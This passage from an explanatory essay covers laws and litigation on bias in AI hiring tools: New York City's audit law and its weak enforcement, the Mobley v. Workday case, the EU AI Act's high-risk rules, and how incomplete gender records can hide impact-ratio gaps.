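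An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. It also requires them to tell applicants about the AI and bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Zip codes in the United States correlate strongly with race but very weakly with gender, so women benefit mainly from the ban on discriminatory effects. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

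### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool that selects women at half the rate of men is lawful under this law if the employer publishes the figure. That figure could, however, help someone bring a Title VII case. The audit doesn't test whether the tool predicts anything useful or treats equally qualified men and women alike. One audit can combine several employers' records, so a published ratio may average over many jobs and hide gaps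 in some of them, as happened with pymetrics.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it. The published ratios are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general, since an employer with a bad result has the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

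The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers if the city doesn't look for violations.

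### Mobley v. Workday

A major US lawsuit over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruiting software employers use to collect and screen applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

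Workday argued that discrimination law did not cover it because it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers delegate the job of rejecting applicants to it. She had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sold a tool that screened out every graduate of historically Black colleges, without telling its customers. Under Workday's argument, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case. Amazon's models penalized graduates of two women's colleges in much the same way, though Amazon did not intend them to.

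Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed and dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). The plaintiffs first raised gender in November 2025, when they asked to add three people and claims of sex discrimination under Title VII and California law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the California claims concerning race, sex and age, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed a new claim about Asian Americans, which one plaintiff had added without the court's permission. Claims for Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring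 tools on notice*, 2026). At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence about what the software does.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Workday disputes the claim. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the job's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This defense relies on fairness through unawareness. It addresses disparate treatment, but the surviving claims are about disparate impact, which proxies for protected characteristics can cause.

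The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for a class action in September 2026. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that its customers configure the tools and make the decisions, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000.

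It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. By the plaintiffs' figures, people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Most applicants will therefore report rejection from both sets of employers, whatever the software does. A better test would compare women's and men's selection rates at the same employer before and after it turned on a feature.

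### What the Workday records could reveal

Such a comparison would be among the best evidence about any hiring tool, because it would cover real applicants at many employers that did not volunteer to be studied. But the plaintiffs may never get the data for it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant records or its own bias tests. The customers own their records, so the plaintiffs have to seek them from each employer, and some employers have told them to ask Workday instead. The tests are privileged because Workday's lawyers chose the data for them in order to give legal advice. PYMNTS, summarizing an article by three lawyers, writes that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its audits, which might allow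 the plaintiffs' experts to run their own tests.

The magistrate judge also ordered Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire. These reports could show how many women Workday employs in each broad type of job, but not how many women applied or what the software recommended.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias tests so that the tests stay legally privileged. This is sensible advice for a company, but if most companies follow it, the best evidence about hiring tools will stay secret.

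### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment and selection software as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to its preamble, such tools can strongly affect people's careers and livelihoods, and may perpetuate historical discrimination against groups including women. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

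Privacy law could hinder this, so the AI Act contains an exception. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the AI Act lets a provider of a high-risk system process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

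Gender is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, so a provider doesn't need the exception to test for a gap between men and women. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data and may not collect more than the test requires. Checking whether a tool disadvantages Muslim women or disabled women is harder because religion and health are on the list.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, reportedly to December 2027. EU equality law already forbids direct sex discrimination and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Rejected applicants in the EU also struggle to obtain evidence. In the *Meister* case (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an applicant who suspected discrimination had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But if an employer refuses to disclose anything,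 a national court may count that against the employer.

### Measuring a gap takes a record of gender

All of these rules depend on someone knowing which applicants are women. An employer that never asks can truthfully say it did not use gender, but it can't calculate an impact ratio or find out whether other data is acting as a proxy for gender. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages, according to Bot Mutiny, and Workday now cites this against the plaintiffs.

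Partial records can mislead as well. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.8. Half of the men state their gender, regardless of the result. Among the women, 60 percent of those who advance state it, but only 40 percent of those rejected, perhaps because a form at a later stage asks again. The recorded data then show 240 women advanced and 240 rejected:

$$\frac{240/480}{250/500} = 1.0$$

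New York City's rules require auditors to report how many people have no recorded gender or race, but the city doesn't let auditors guess the missing information from names.

An employer can largely avoid the conflict by asking for gender on a separate form, keeping the answers from both recruiters and the scoring model, and using them only for audits. The US Uniform Guidelines have long called for such records. The EEOC now plans to repeal the record-keeping requirements in a separate proposal, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*. In December 2026 it also voted 2–1 to end a 1966 rule that made companies report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not show whether a screening tool was biased, but they could identify companies with unusually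 few women in technical jobs, where an investigator might have started.
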